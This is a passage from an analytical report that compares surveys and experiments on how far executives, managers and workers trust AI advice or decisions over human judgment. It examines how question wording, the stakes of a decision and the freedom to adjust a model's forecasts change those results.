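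Confluent, whose business is supplying real-time data, has an interest in how people read these numbers. EconoTimes' *Confluent Director Says 62% of Executives Use AI in Decisions* describes an October 2026 newspaper commentary in which one of the company's directors cited them. The director was concerned about the reliability of the information that companies feed to AI, and the commentary also cited a finding that 91% of executives would be more confident with real-time insights. The article's headline omits that the 62% figure refers to using AI in the majority of decisions.

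ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them* reports on a survey by TeamViewer, which sells remote access and support software. More than six in ten executives said they would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight, but only four in ten IT decision-makers agreed, and three in ten of those in the UK. 70% of executives would trust AI to forecast business scenarios, compared with half of the IT decision-makers.

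### How much depends on the question

The wording in this table comes from the sponsors' announcements or press accounts of the surveys. The last row repeats the Siemens question for comparison.

| Survey | What respondents said | Share of executives | Judgment set against the AI | AI advises or decides | Stakes named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2026 | Trust AI more than their own judgment | 32.8% | Their own | Not specified | No |
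| Charter, 2026 | Favor AI over a knowledgeable colleague | Over twice the workers' share | A colleague's | Advises | No |
| SAP, 2025 | More confidence in AI for advice | 74% | Family and friends', or colleagues and friends' | Advises | No |
| SAP, 2025 | Would override a planned decision based on AI insights | 44% | Their own | Advises (decides, in the infographic) | No |
| SAP, 2025 | Would trust AI to make business decisions for them | 38% | Nobody's in particular | Decides | No |
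| Confluent, 2026 | Rely on AI more than on colleagues | 46% | Colleagues' | Advises | No |
| Confluent, 2026 | Second-guess themselves when AI disagrees | 70% | Their own | Advises | No |
| TeamViewer | Would trust AI to decide without human oversight | Over 60% | Nobody's in particular | Decides | No |
| Siemens, 2019 | Organization would side with the AI | 56% | The head of operations' | Advises | Costly repair, no sum |

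A single executive could give answers consistent with nearly all of these results. Imagine a finance director who uses a chatbot every day and prefers its business advice to that of friends, once dropped a plan after it found a flaw, and lets software reorder office supplies without asking. This director could say yes to all three of SAP's items, which cover preferring AI's business advice, overriding a planned decision because of AI, and trusting AI to make some business decisions. The same director might well say no when asked whether AI's judgment is generally better than their own, and might turn to the head of operations in a dispute over a machine.

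Most of these statements don't include a frequency. An executive who would do it once in ten years could agree that they "would override a planned decision", and one with only trivial decisions in mind could agree that they "would trust AI to make business decisions". Charter's question is harder to agree to, because agreeing means ranking AI above oneself in general. This may be why Charter's 32.8% is lower than SAP's 44%, although the two samples also differ in company size and seniority, and the press release and infographic differ in how they describe the questions that some of SAP's respondents answered.

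Logg and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on an algorithm over someone else's estimate than over their own. If executives behave the same way, more of them should favor AI over a colleague than over themselves, and a survey that asks only about the respondent's own judgment will understate how readily they would let AI overrule a colleague. However, the experiment used strangers, and executives have reasons to respect a longtime colleague that don't apply to a stranger on the internet. Charter asked the same people both questions, so its full results could show which effect is stronger among executives, though the published ratios can't.

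Surveys of workers can produce very different results when they ask different but reasonable questions. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026), released in August 2026, the month of Charter's fieldwork, reported on a survey of more than 1,000 employed Americans by Resume Now, a company with an AI tool for writing résumés. It found that 97% turn first to their own judgment or to coworkers and managers, leaving 3% who start with AI. In Charter's survey, 16.3% of staff trust AI above themselves. These figures may both be accurate, because Charter questioned only people who use AI at work, and anyone can think a problem over first, then decide that the AI's answer is better.

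Questions about oversight vary just as much. Six in ten of TeamViewer's respondents trusted AI to make decisions. *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight*, published by SalesTechStar, reports that 17% of US adults who use AI at work told the outsourcing firm Connext that it can run with minimal human involvement. The difference in rank between the two groups surely contributes to the gap, but it is also easier to agree that AI can be trusted to make decisions than that it can run on its own.

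### Why the surveys don't form a trend

The Siemens, SAP and Charter surveys can't show whether executives' faith in AI has risen or fallen since 2019, because they differ in nearly everything, not just the year. Faith appears to have risen sharply if Siemens' 56% is compared with SAP's 74%, and to have fallen sharply if it is compared with Charter's 32.8%.

Siemens asked industrial leaders to predict what their organization would choose in one specific dispute. SAP asked top executives of very large US companies about generative AI and about themselves. Charter's executives came from companies with as few as 100 employees, and Confluent's were all British. Results from the same 300 executives in SAP's survey ranged from 38% to 74%, a spread of 36 points, depending on the question. Different questions alone could therefore easily explain an 18-point difference between two surveys six years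 apart.

Measuring a trend requires asking comparable people the same question year after year. Such data exist for AI use. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analyzed repeated Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees and found that the share who use AI frequently rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. No comparable data connect the Siemens result to the present. Repeating Charter's survey every year would only partly help, because Charter surveys people who use AI at work. That group is growing, so its average trust in AI could fall simply because more reluctant colleagues had joined it.

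### Why executives and managers trust AI more than their staff do

The evidence for the gap between ranks is stronger, because Charter asked everyone the same question at the same time. Brian Elliott, a former Slack executive who co-wrote Charter's report, has offered several explanations for the gap in the press.

One explanation is that leaders and staff ask AI for different things. Much of a leader's work is summaries and high-level answers, which AI is good at, while an individual worker needs a specific answer to today's problem, where AI's gaps are more apparent. In Peck's article, Elliott describes technology executives who build a prototype with AI over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it quickly into a working product, without appreciating how much harder that part is. Similarly, the factory executive sees a one-page forecast for a machine that the head of operations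 can observe directly.

Elliott thinks pressure may be the biggest cause. Leaders are expected to move fast and have an answer to everything, and AI supplies confident answers quickly. Elliott gave Batchelder the example of a chief financial officer who runs the marketing chief's campaign through ChatGPT and then questions her about it, trusting the chatbot over a colleague who has spent weeks on the campaign and has private information that the chatbot lacks. This resembles the refurbishment dispute, except that the AI is a general-purpose chatbot rather than a model with a track record.

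The third explanation is that executives have less to fear from a mistake. Elliott says this is "almost certainly" why they are so much more likely to use output they doubt. That may be true, but the ratio doesn't measure fear. Executives may also be freer to accept an imperfect answer, or they may use AI for rough drafts that other people will correct.

Charter's reported results don't test any of these explanations directly, but they fit poorly with two of them. If job security and the pressure to have all the answers both increase with rank, executives should trust AI more than managers do, and they don't. Perhaps managers feel more pressure and executives more security, and the two effects cancel out. The explanation about summaries fits better, since managers also spend much of their time on other people's work, but it would need its own test. Researchers could ask the same people a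 broad question and a detailed one, and see whether the gap between ranks is narrower on the detailed one.

Experiments support part of the first explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, so staff who run into AI's errors every day should trust it less. The caution of TeamViewer's IT decision-makers would fit this finding if they see more failures than the executives do. But Charter's executives say they check the facts more often than workers do, and people who check more should find more mistakes. Either AI makes fewer mistakes on executives' questions, or executives check less thoroughly, or some of the 81% were reporting what they intend to do rather than what they actually do.

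Heavier use is another candidate. Makridis found that by early 2026 the share of senior leaders who used AI frequently was in the low 40s, in percent, against the low 20s for individual contributors. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain:

gap explained = difference in the share of frequent users × difference in trust between frequent and other users

The share of people who use AI often is about 20 points higher among executives than among staff. If frequent users were 40 points more likely than others to trust AI over themselves, which would be a very large effect, heavier use would account for 8 of the 16.5 points between executives and staff in Charter's data. The estimate is crude because Makridis counted all employees and Charter counted only those who use AI. People may also use AI often because they already trust it.

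Age seems to matter less than rank. Elliott told Batchelder that Charter found sharper divides by career stage than by age. The article also cites a Gallup survey of young Americans, in which 69% of those with jobs trusted work done without AI more than work done with its help. But few people under 30 are executives, so some of that skepticism may come from being junior rather than young.

Workers may also trust AI more than they admit. In Charter's survey, 36% of AI users had hidden their use of it from a manager, colleague or client, most commonly for fear of seeming incompetent, according to International Business Times. Charter's researchers also interviewed 91 workers and found that the threat of losing jobs to AI was a central tension. A worker who says AI has better judgment is making the case for being replaced. Executives can be candid, or even exaggerate, with less risk to their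 own jobs. Elliott puts the odds of an AI taking over as chief executive at "excruciatingly low".

Charter's survey probably understates the gap because it left out people who don't use AI at work. Many ordinary employees are in this group. Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don't* (2026) reports that 33% of employees in a global survey by the software company WalkMe had not used AI at all. If most of these employees would rather trust themselves, the share of all employees who put AI's judgment above their own is lower than 16.3%. Charter also left out executives who don't use AI, but Makridis' results suggest that they make up a smaller share of executives than non-users do of employees.

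## Do higher stakes make managers less willing?

The stakes of a decision have four parts: the sum at risk, whether the company can undo the decision, whether anyone could get hurt, and who bears the loss. In the refurbishment dispute, the sum is the cost of the work if the AI is wrong and the cost of a breakdown if the head of operations is wrong. The company can't undo the refurbishment once it has paid for it, but if it waits, it can still choose to refurbish next month, provided the machine lasts that long. A failing machine might also injure an operator. The loss could fall on shareholders, an insurer or the career of the executive who signed the order.

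These four parts don't always rise together. A $5 million order for components that the supplier will take back is less risky than a $1 million order that the company can't cancel. A larger sum also needn't change the best choice if it raises the cost of both possible mistakes in the same proportion. When a survey question describes a decision only as "critical", each respondent has to guess which of the four parts makes it so.

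A clean test changes one detail of the scenario at random and keeps the rest the same. For instance, half the executives could read that the supplier takes back unused parts, and the other half that it doesn't. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from that detail. The AI's stated accuracy also has to stay the same. Otherwise, an executive who rejects AI for a dangerous task may be doubting its accuracy rather than reacting to the danger.

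Such a test needs a fairly large sample. If raising the stakes lowered the share siding with the AI from 56% to 46%, researchers would need about 390 executives for each version of the question to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If Siemens had split its 515 respondents between two versions, it could have reliably detected only a drop of about 12 points or more.

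### Serious and trivial tasks

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more or less averse to algorithms when mistakes have graver consequences. The participants were 143 students at a German university of applied sciences. Each played a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or human experts would provide a service to customers, and each saw only one of six services.

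For every service, the students learned that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. A card drawn from a pack of ten then decided the outcome. The algorithm's pack had seven winning cards and the experts' pack had six. A winning card paid €4, on top of €2 for taking part, so choosing the experts cost a student 40 cents on average. Because the students knew the odds, Filiz and colleagues counted every choice of the experts as algorithm aversion.

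Before choosing, the students rated how serious their scenario was, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Students | Average seriousness | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 24 | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving service | 25 | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 22 | 8.7 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 23 | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 24 | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 25 | 5.5 | 76% |

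Filiz and colleagues found that students chose the algorithm less often when the decision was more serious. Only 51% chose it for the three most serious services, compared with 71% for the other three. The difference is statistically significant, but the sample is so small that the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 36 points. Across all the students, each extra point of seriousness was associated with a fall of 3.9 percentage points in the chance of choosing the algorithm. Filiz and colleagues had expected people to think harder about a serious decision and so choose the algorithm, which had the better odds, more often. They call the result "the tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people turned down the better odds most often where a failure would do the most damage.

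The experiment didn't separate seriousness from the kind of task. Reading a scan differs from choosing a recipe in complexity, familiarity and the moral weight people attach to it, as well as in how much harm a mistake can do. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest varying the seriousness within one task, for example by comparing scans for a life-threatening disease with scans for a minor one.

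The researchers tried to rule out other explanations by sorting the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. The split by seriousness produced the largest difference. Sorting by how widely algorithms already do the work produced the next largest, with 68% choosing the algorithm for the more established uses and 53% for the others. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But the three most serious services are also the three in which a mistake could kill or imprison someone, so regrouping can't show whether the students were reacting to serious consequences in general or to harm to people in particular.

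The students in Filiz and colleagues' experiment had the same €4 at stake in every scenario, and none of the six scenarios was chiefly about a large financial loss. The result is some evidence that people avoid algorithms when others could get hurt, but it doesn't show what executives do when a repair bill rises from thousands to millions. Filiz and colleagues suspect that raising the prize from €4 to €8 would have made little difference, but they didn't test this.

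Other evidence on serious consequences is mixed. Filiz and colleagues describe a vignette study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova that varied how badly an algorithm's mistake affected people, for example by wrongly denying them a job or a loan. Severity had no effect on participants' aversion to the algorithm. However, their pay did not depend on their answers and they had no clear evidence that the algorithm was the better choice, so they lost nothing by disliking it.

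Investing would be a good setting for testing whether larger sums alone increase algorithm aversion, because researchers could raise the amount without changing the task. Filiz and colleagues cite two papers on algorithms in investing, by Germann and Merkle and by Niszczota and Kaszás, but to define algorithm aversion, not as evidence that larger sums increase it.

### Raising the stakes within one task

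Two recent experiments kept the task and the AI the same and changed what participants could win or lose. They point in opposite directions.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. Participants could always answer "I don't know", and some could consult an AI that the researchers had set up to be wrong almost every time. Some participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and lost nothing for "I don't know". Others had no money at stake.

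Having money at stake made people rely on the AI somewhat less. In a study of 812 people, those who could use the AI consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.4 when it wasn't. They answered 17% of the questions correctly with money at stake and 10% without. In the next study, with 843 people, the researchers restated the stakes before every question. The stakes reduced AI use from 5.3 questions to 4.5 and raised accuracy from 11% to 16%. Accuracy also rose, from 7% to 14%, in a study where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

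The correction was only partial. Even with money at stake, participants with access to the AI said "I don't know" to at most 8% of the questions, while those without it said it to 21–41%, depending on the study. Because the advice was bad, the experiment can't show whether higher stakes would also make people reject good advice.

Older work suggests that higher stakes might make managers less willing to let AI override employees. *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), examined when people follow a simple rule for making predictions. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, an article on algorithms in forensic science, paying people for good performance made them use the rule less and do worse. This happened whether the researchers paid for each correct judgment or rewarded the best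 performer in a group. Warning people that abandoning the rule would backfire made them use it more. Money may therefore push people towards their own judgment whether the advice is good or bad.

Johnson (2025) found in *Raising the Stakes* that participants overrelied on AI more when the stakes rose. The 52 participants, recruited online through Prolific, diagnosed an invented bone disease in virtual creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images with recommendations from an AI that was correct on 28 of them.

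Johnson randomly assigned participants to low or raised stakes. With low stakes, the disease was mild, and participants expected a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. With raised stakes, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive, and participants expected a £4.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end. The raised-stakes group took longer over each case but was no more accurate, and it made more mistakes on images the AI got wrong.

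Copying the AI was an especially poor strategy for that group, because a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%, enough for part of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one. Johnson suggests that people who were unsure of their own judgment may have deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps because this let them share the responsibility.

Johnson also reports that participants with raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought. The published estimates support only the weaker claim that extra time stopped helping. With low stakes, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds (a factor of 3.09) that participants would stick to a correct diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. Raising the stakes multiplied that factor by 0.32, bringing it to about 1, so there is little sign that extra time did any harm.

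This experiment changed the money, the accuracy target and the danger of the disease at once, so it can't show which mattered. Participants may not even have felt the difference, since both groups gave the diagnoses the same median importance rating. Marcoccia and colleagues changed only the money and tested far more people, so their finding that higher stakes reduce reliance deserves more weight. Still, they compared no money with a few cents, and the most anyone stood to lose in either experiment was £4.50.

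Participants in both experiments also weighed the AI against their own judgment, whereas the students in the experiment by Filiz and colleagues weighed it against someone else's.

### Dangerous and expensive tasks in surveys

Executives seem warier of AI when a mistake could hurt someone. Georgia CEO's *47% of Large-Company Executives Comfortable with AI Agents* (2025) describes a survey of US executives at companies with at least 5,000 employees, commissioned by the conversational AI company NLX. In the survey, 47% were comfortable with agentic AI, software that carries out tasks by itself, making decisions and completing tasks for customers, and another 40% said it depended on the task. But only 22% would be comfortable with it prescribing medication, and 14% with it handling air traffic control.

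More than half of the executives who gave general approval must therefore not have chosen medication when they considered specific tasks. Perhaps they had pictured something harmless, like planning a trip, which was one of the most popular choices. However, the answers don't isolate the effect of danger, because the executives may have thought that AI was better at booking hotels than at directing aircraft.

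Zapier's *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* is more relevant to costly decisions. Zapier sells automation software, including a feature that pauses an automated task until a person approves it, and it surveyed 518 executives at companies with an AI policy. The 45% in the title combines two groups. At 30% of the companies, AI does most tasks by itself and people step in only for high-stakes actions. Another 15% let AI work without human approval, whatever the stakes. At 29%, people approve most of the AI's actions, and at the remaining 26%, they approve every action they can feasibly review.

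So three in ten companies openly base authority on the stakes of a decision. Zapier doesn't define "high-stakes" in these results, so one company might apply the term to a $500 refund and another only to a plant shutdown.

Zapier also asked executives which actions they would let AI take without telling them first. Of these executives, 79% would let it update a customer record, 72% schedule a meeting with someone outside the company, 61% post on the company's social media account, and 60% approve a budget line under $1,000. The AI has the same freedom to act in all four cases, so greater autonomy can't explain the decline. But the tasks differ in kind as well as in stakes, and an executive might object to the social media post simply because they expect AI's writing to be dull.

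Zapier found that 60% would let the AI approve the small budget line without telling them beforehand. This contradicts its own summary that if AI touches the budget, "most want a human in the room".

In the same survey, the policy on when a person must approve the AI's work depends on regulatory requirements at 66% of companies, on whether the action can be undone at 52%, and on its dollar value or business impact at 49%. So reversibility is at least as common a test as money, although Siemens left it out of the Maintain-AI vignette and most of the later surveys don't mention it either.

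In separate research by Zapier, 98% of leaders said companies should never fully automate some business-critical workflows, and 83% wanted AI to make mistakes no more than 5% of the time in high-stakes operations. Most Siemens respondents would have accepted far more errors by letting an AI with 60% accuracy control a plant's daily settings. But that AI only had to beat staff who were right half the time, while Zapier asked about tasks such as approvals and invoices, where people presumably expect to be right nearly always. Without the same question about low-stakes operations, the 83% isn't evidence that higher stakes raised anyone's standards.

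### Autonomy can look like stakes

Several surveys that seem to show caution about high stakes actually measure caution about AI acting by itself, whatever the stakes.

SAS, which sells data and AI software, commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). The research firm IDC collected the data (SAS, German press release, 2026). SAS's *The Data and AI Impact Report* found that 76% trusted generative AI but only 66% trusted agentic AI. SAS says this is because "trust drops as autonomy scales", which is plausible, but agents are also newer and respondents may have had less experience with them. Neither question mentioned the cost of a mistake, so the gap doesn't show whether higher stakes reduce trust.

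Of the respondents, 97.2% said they override at least some of AI's recommendations. That could include people who nearly always follow the AI, since one rejected recommendation is enough to count. Their most common reason was that the AI hadn't adequately explained how it reached its answer. Semafor reports that respondents cited this more than twice as often as the answer being wrong.

Other surveys suggest that executives would often do without an explanation, even for important decisions. In a Harris Poll for the AI software company Dataiku, reported in Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, 72% of 800 senior executives said they would approve critical decisions by AI agents without being able to review the reasoning. SAS itself co-sponsored a survey in which 63% of banking executives said they would accept a less transparent model if it performed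 better. Executives can more easily insist on an explanation when doing so doesn't mean giving up better performance.

FT Longitude, which also surveyed industrial leaders for Siemens, conducted that bank survey in June and July 2026, questioning 300 executives in 31 countries. Microsoft co-sponsored it. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 10% said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks, and 76% expected it to do so within five years.

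A bank can handle a great deal of money through individually small decisions, so these figures are weak evidence that high stakes don't deter executives. If a model approves 10,000 loans of $5,000 each, it controls $50 million, yet one bad loan costs the bank at most about $5,000. The bank can also watch the losses and tighten the rules before it has lent the rest. A factory executive with one important machine can't learn from small mistakes in this way. The bank's danger is that the model makes the same mistake on thousands of loans before anyone notices. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 19% of the banks monitor in real time whether their models are drifting from expected performance, and 42% lack a defined "kill switch" to turn off a model that crosses preset limits.

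The 76% is also a forecast of what banks will do, and an executive may expect a change without wanting it. When asked what limits autonomous decisions, 79% of the executives named a lack of trust in their data quality and 77% named regulation or compliance. Either concern could apply to a small loan as much as to a large one.

The clearest change in attitudes to autonomy appears in surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, which asks its readers and panel members about AI agents. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the share of companies willing to let agents change live software without human review fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed it and another 24% were building towards it within a year. The permission covered only certain low-risk agents or changes, so high stakes can't explain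 the drop.

The fall may not reflect a real change of mind either. The July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups. The August group had only 140 people, and the 56% excludes those whose companies didn't use autonomous agents. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, which was even larger among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. Plumb also reports that 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before release had seen at least one system pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. An executive who had seen that happen might well want a person to check even minor changes.

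ASIS's *You're Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers* describes a survey by the business software company Workday in which 40% of respondents were comfortable with AI making critical financial decisions, while 24% were comfortable with AI operating without direct human oversight. The comparison is rough, but the lack of oversight put off more people than financial importance did. A better survey would ask about supervised and unsupervised AI for both small and large sums.

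### Is there a sum at which executives change their minds?

None of these experiments or surveys identifies a sum at which executives stop siding with the AI. The only specific business expense they include is Zapier's budget line of under $1,000, for which 60% of executives would accept the AI's approval. Zapier didn't ask the same executives about $10,000 or $1 million, so that share might fall steeply or hardly at all as the sum grows.

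Many companies have spending limits for AI. About half of those in Zapier's survey base approval rules on dollar value or business impact. But even a published list of these limits wouldn't show whether higher stakes make managers less willing to let AI override experienced employees. With a $50,000 limit, a person has to approve anything larger, but that person may approve every purchase the AI recommends.

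A single dollar threshold would probably be misleading. A $5 million mistake equals 5% of annual revenue for the smallest companies that qualified for the Siemens survey, but 0.05% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Researchers looking for a threshold would therefore need to know the size of each executive's company.

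## Do managers follow AI advice when they have to choose?

Most of the experiments described so far used students and paid online participants. Managers may respond differently, since much of their job is deciding whose advice to take and defending those decisions. A few research teams have recruited managers and executives for experiments on AI. Most of these managers only said what they would do in a hypothetical scenario, but the comparison groups still show what changed their answers.

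### An investment recommended by an AI

In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) asked 150 senior executives to judge a hypothetical R&D investment and compared the effect of advice from an AI-based system with that of advice from people. Executives trusted the AI's advice more, responded to it more favorably and considered the resulting decision better. Keding and Meissner attribute the effect partly to trust in the adviser and partly to the impression that a decision made with AI follows a more structured process.

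The experiment can't establish that the executives trusted the advice too much, which the paper calls overreliance, because the investment was invented and so never succeeded or failed. Algorithm appreciation, or trusting an AI's advice more than a person's, is a mistake only if the AI deserved no more trust than the human adviser.

The sample is also small for measuring the size of the effect. If half the executives received each kind of advice, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, so the direction of this result is more reliable than any estimate of its size.

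The same two researchers describe a related experiment in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*. They told 140 senior US executives that an AI system for evaluating business opportunities had recommended investing in a new technology, then asked how likely they were to invest and how much they would commit. Depending on their decision-making style, some executives said they would commit up to 18% more than others who got the same advice.

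The article sorts executives into three types. Skeptics want to understand an analysis in detail before they commit and don't follow a recommendation they regard as a black box. Interactors treat the AI as one source among several. Delegators largely hand the decision over, and some use the AI as personal insurance in case things go wrong. Executives who usually put off decisions were happy to delegate, while those with a logical, structured style were reluctant to give up control.

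However, every executive in this experiment received the same AI recommendation, and the article doesn't describe a group that received human advice or none. The 18% could therefore reflect how much different people like to invest, whoever advises them. An impulsive executive might also have committed more after a colleague's tip. The experiment shows that executives with the same forecast can act differently, but not that the AI caused the difference.

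### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In the Harvard Business Review article *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed more than 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and asked them to privately forecast the price a month later. Some then discussed the question with their peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast.

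The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5 on average, and the people who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2. Both groups were too optimistic, but the discussion had improved forecasts and ChatGPT had made them worse. The ChatGPT users also became more overconfident.

This is the best evidence of overreliance among managers, because the actual price showed which way they should have revised their forecasts. But it comes from forecasts of a single company's share price. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the more optimistic group would have looked wiser with the same reasoning. The growth in confidence is harder to attribute to luck, because a month's movement in a share price is very hard to predict and talking to a chatbot does little to change that.

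The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of consulting ChatGPT from the effect of missing a discussion. Managers in a discussion hear objections from people who disagree with them, while someone alone with a chatbot may hear none, which could explain part of ChatGPT's apparent harm. In the refurbishment dispute, the head of operations objects, so an executive who listens is in a better position than the managers who consulted ChatGPT.

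### A minority vote for the machine

Managers may be open to sharing decisions with an AI, rather than simply following or ignoring it, as long as people keep most of the influence. In *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021) asked managers how acceptable they found different divisions of influence between people and machines. Acceptance rose with the human share until the split reached about 70% human and 30% machine, then leveled off. These were again opinions about hypothetical arrangements.

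A 30% share is easy to apply to a number. If a model expects a machine to last two months and the head of operations expects 14, the weighted forecast is:

0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 2 = 10.4 months

Averaging works badly here, although it often improves forecasts when errors in either direction do about equal harm. Refurbishing the machine after ten months would be eight months too late if the model is right, and earlier than necessary if the head of operations is right. Giving the AI 30% of the vote also doesn't settle a yes-or-no dispute. The AI always loses to a single person who holds the other 70%, but if the executive and the head of operations hold 35% each, the executive and the AI together outvote the head of operations. Managers who want people to keep the majority could therefore side with the AI against a colleague, as 56% of Siemens' respondents expected their organizations to do.

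### Letting people adjust the forecast

The clearest evidence on what raises acceptance comes from people who weren't managers but whose pay depended on their choice. Dietvorst and colleagues, in their experiments on adjustable forecasts, gave participants nine facts about each of a set of real high school seniors and asked them to estimate how the students had ranked on a standardized math test. A statistical model used the same nine facts. Participants knew that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus of up to $5 in the laboratory or $0.50 online.

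The researchers randomly varied what participants could do to the model's forecasts if they chose the model.

| Permitted changes | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

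People were far more willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts a little. Cutting the maximum change from ten percentiles to two had no detectable effect on their willingness. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by 5.0 percentiles on average when allowed ten, and by 1.3 when allowed two. They seem to have wanted some influence over the result more than they wanted to make any particular correction.

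The adjustments did little to improve accuracy. In another study, 818 people online made one round of forecasts, learned how far off they had been and chose a method for the second round. In that round, people who adjusted the model by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average. The error was 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who could adjust it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment.

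Putting these errors together with the laboratory choices gives a rough idea of where the benefit comes from. If 32% of people use a fixed model and the rest trust themselves, the average error is:

0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 ≈ 22.5 percentiles

If 76% use a slightly adjustable model instead, it is:

0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 ≈ 19.5 percentiles

Nearly all of the three-point improvement comes from more people using the model. The calculation assumes that each method would be as accurate for the people it wins over as it was for those who picked it. In the laboratory and online studies in the table, where people could reject the model, they performed better when they could adjust it. But in the first round of the 818-person study, nobody could reject the model. People who couldn't change its forecasts were about as accurate as those who could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, and significantly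 more accurate than those who could change them freely.

People also kept using the model after seeing it make mistakes, contrary to what the first experiments on algorithm aversion suggested. In every group, more than 80% chose to use it in some form for the second round. Among people who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had to accept its forecasts. However, the people who had to accept the forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they received no feedback on their own errors and may have kept a better opinion of their judgment.

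People want influence over forecasts whether they come from a person or an algorithm. In a supplementary study of about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the model's forecasts and others another person's, and described both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person from 21% to 41%. Much apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be a dislike of committing to anyone else's imperfect judgment. People were also about twice as willing to commit to the algorithm as to a stranger described as equally accurate.

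A company could apply this by letting its head of operations move the model's recommended repair date by a couple of weeks. That might win the model more support among staff with little loss of accuracy, but it wouldn't help when the model and the head of operations disagree by a year. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people sometimes improve a forecast by changing it a lot, if they have important information that the algorithm lacks. The participants who forecast students' test scores had no such information, because they and the model had the same nine facts. In a factory, a tight limit on adjustments would prevent large changes based on good inspections as well as those based on bad hunches.

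The researchers also say that a study of professional forecasters would be especially informative. Professionals may care more than online volunteers about whether the permitted change is large enough to matter, so the finding least likely to apply to a plant manager is that allowing a change of two percentiles works as well as allowing ten.

### Fear for jobs

A manager usually has to agree to bring in an AI before it can advise anyone. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, published by the Melbourne Institute, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested what affects that decision in a randomized trial. They recruited 1,995 managers in the United States and Britain through an online panel and showed each manager one of three videos, about two minutes long. One video gave neutral facts about AI companies, another summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, and the third summarized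 evidence that it displaces workers.

The video about displacement lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations and their willingness to argue for it at work by 0.44, compared with the neutral video. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, because most of these managers already liked AI and had little room to become more favorable. But it made managers whose teams seldom used AI about 0.2 standard deviations more willing to argue for AI.

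Managers who saw the displacement video also rated AI's benefits lower and its risks higher, even though the video was about jobs rather than the quality of AI advice. Merritt and colleagues attribute about 40% of the fall in adoption plans to the lower perceived benefits and 30% to the higher perceived risks, with the rest unexplained. This breakdown is less certain than the main result because the researchers randomized the videos but not the managers' beliefs. A manager who had come to dislike AI for some other reason might then rate everything about it less favorably.

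Managers who saw the displacement video also cut their hiring intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, and they were no more willing than the other managers to speak up for hiring or against layoffs. Loyalty to staff therefore doesn't fully explain their reaction, and they appear to have become more cautious about change in general.

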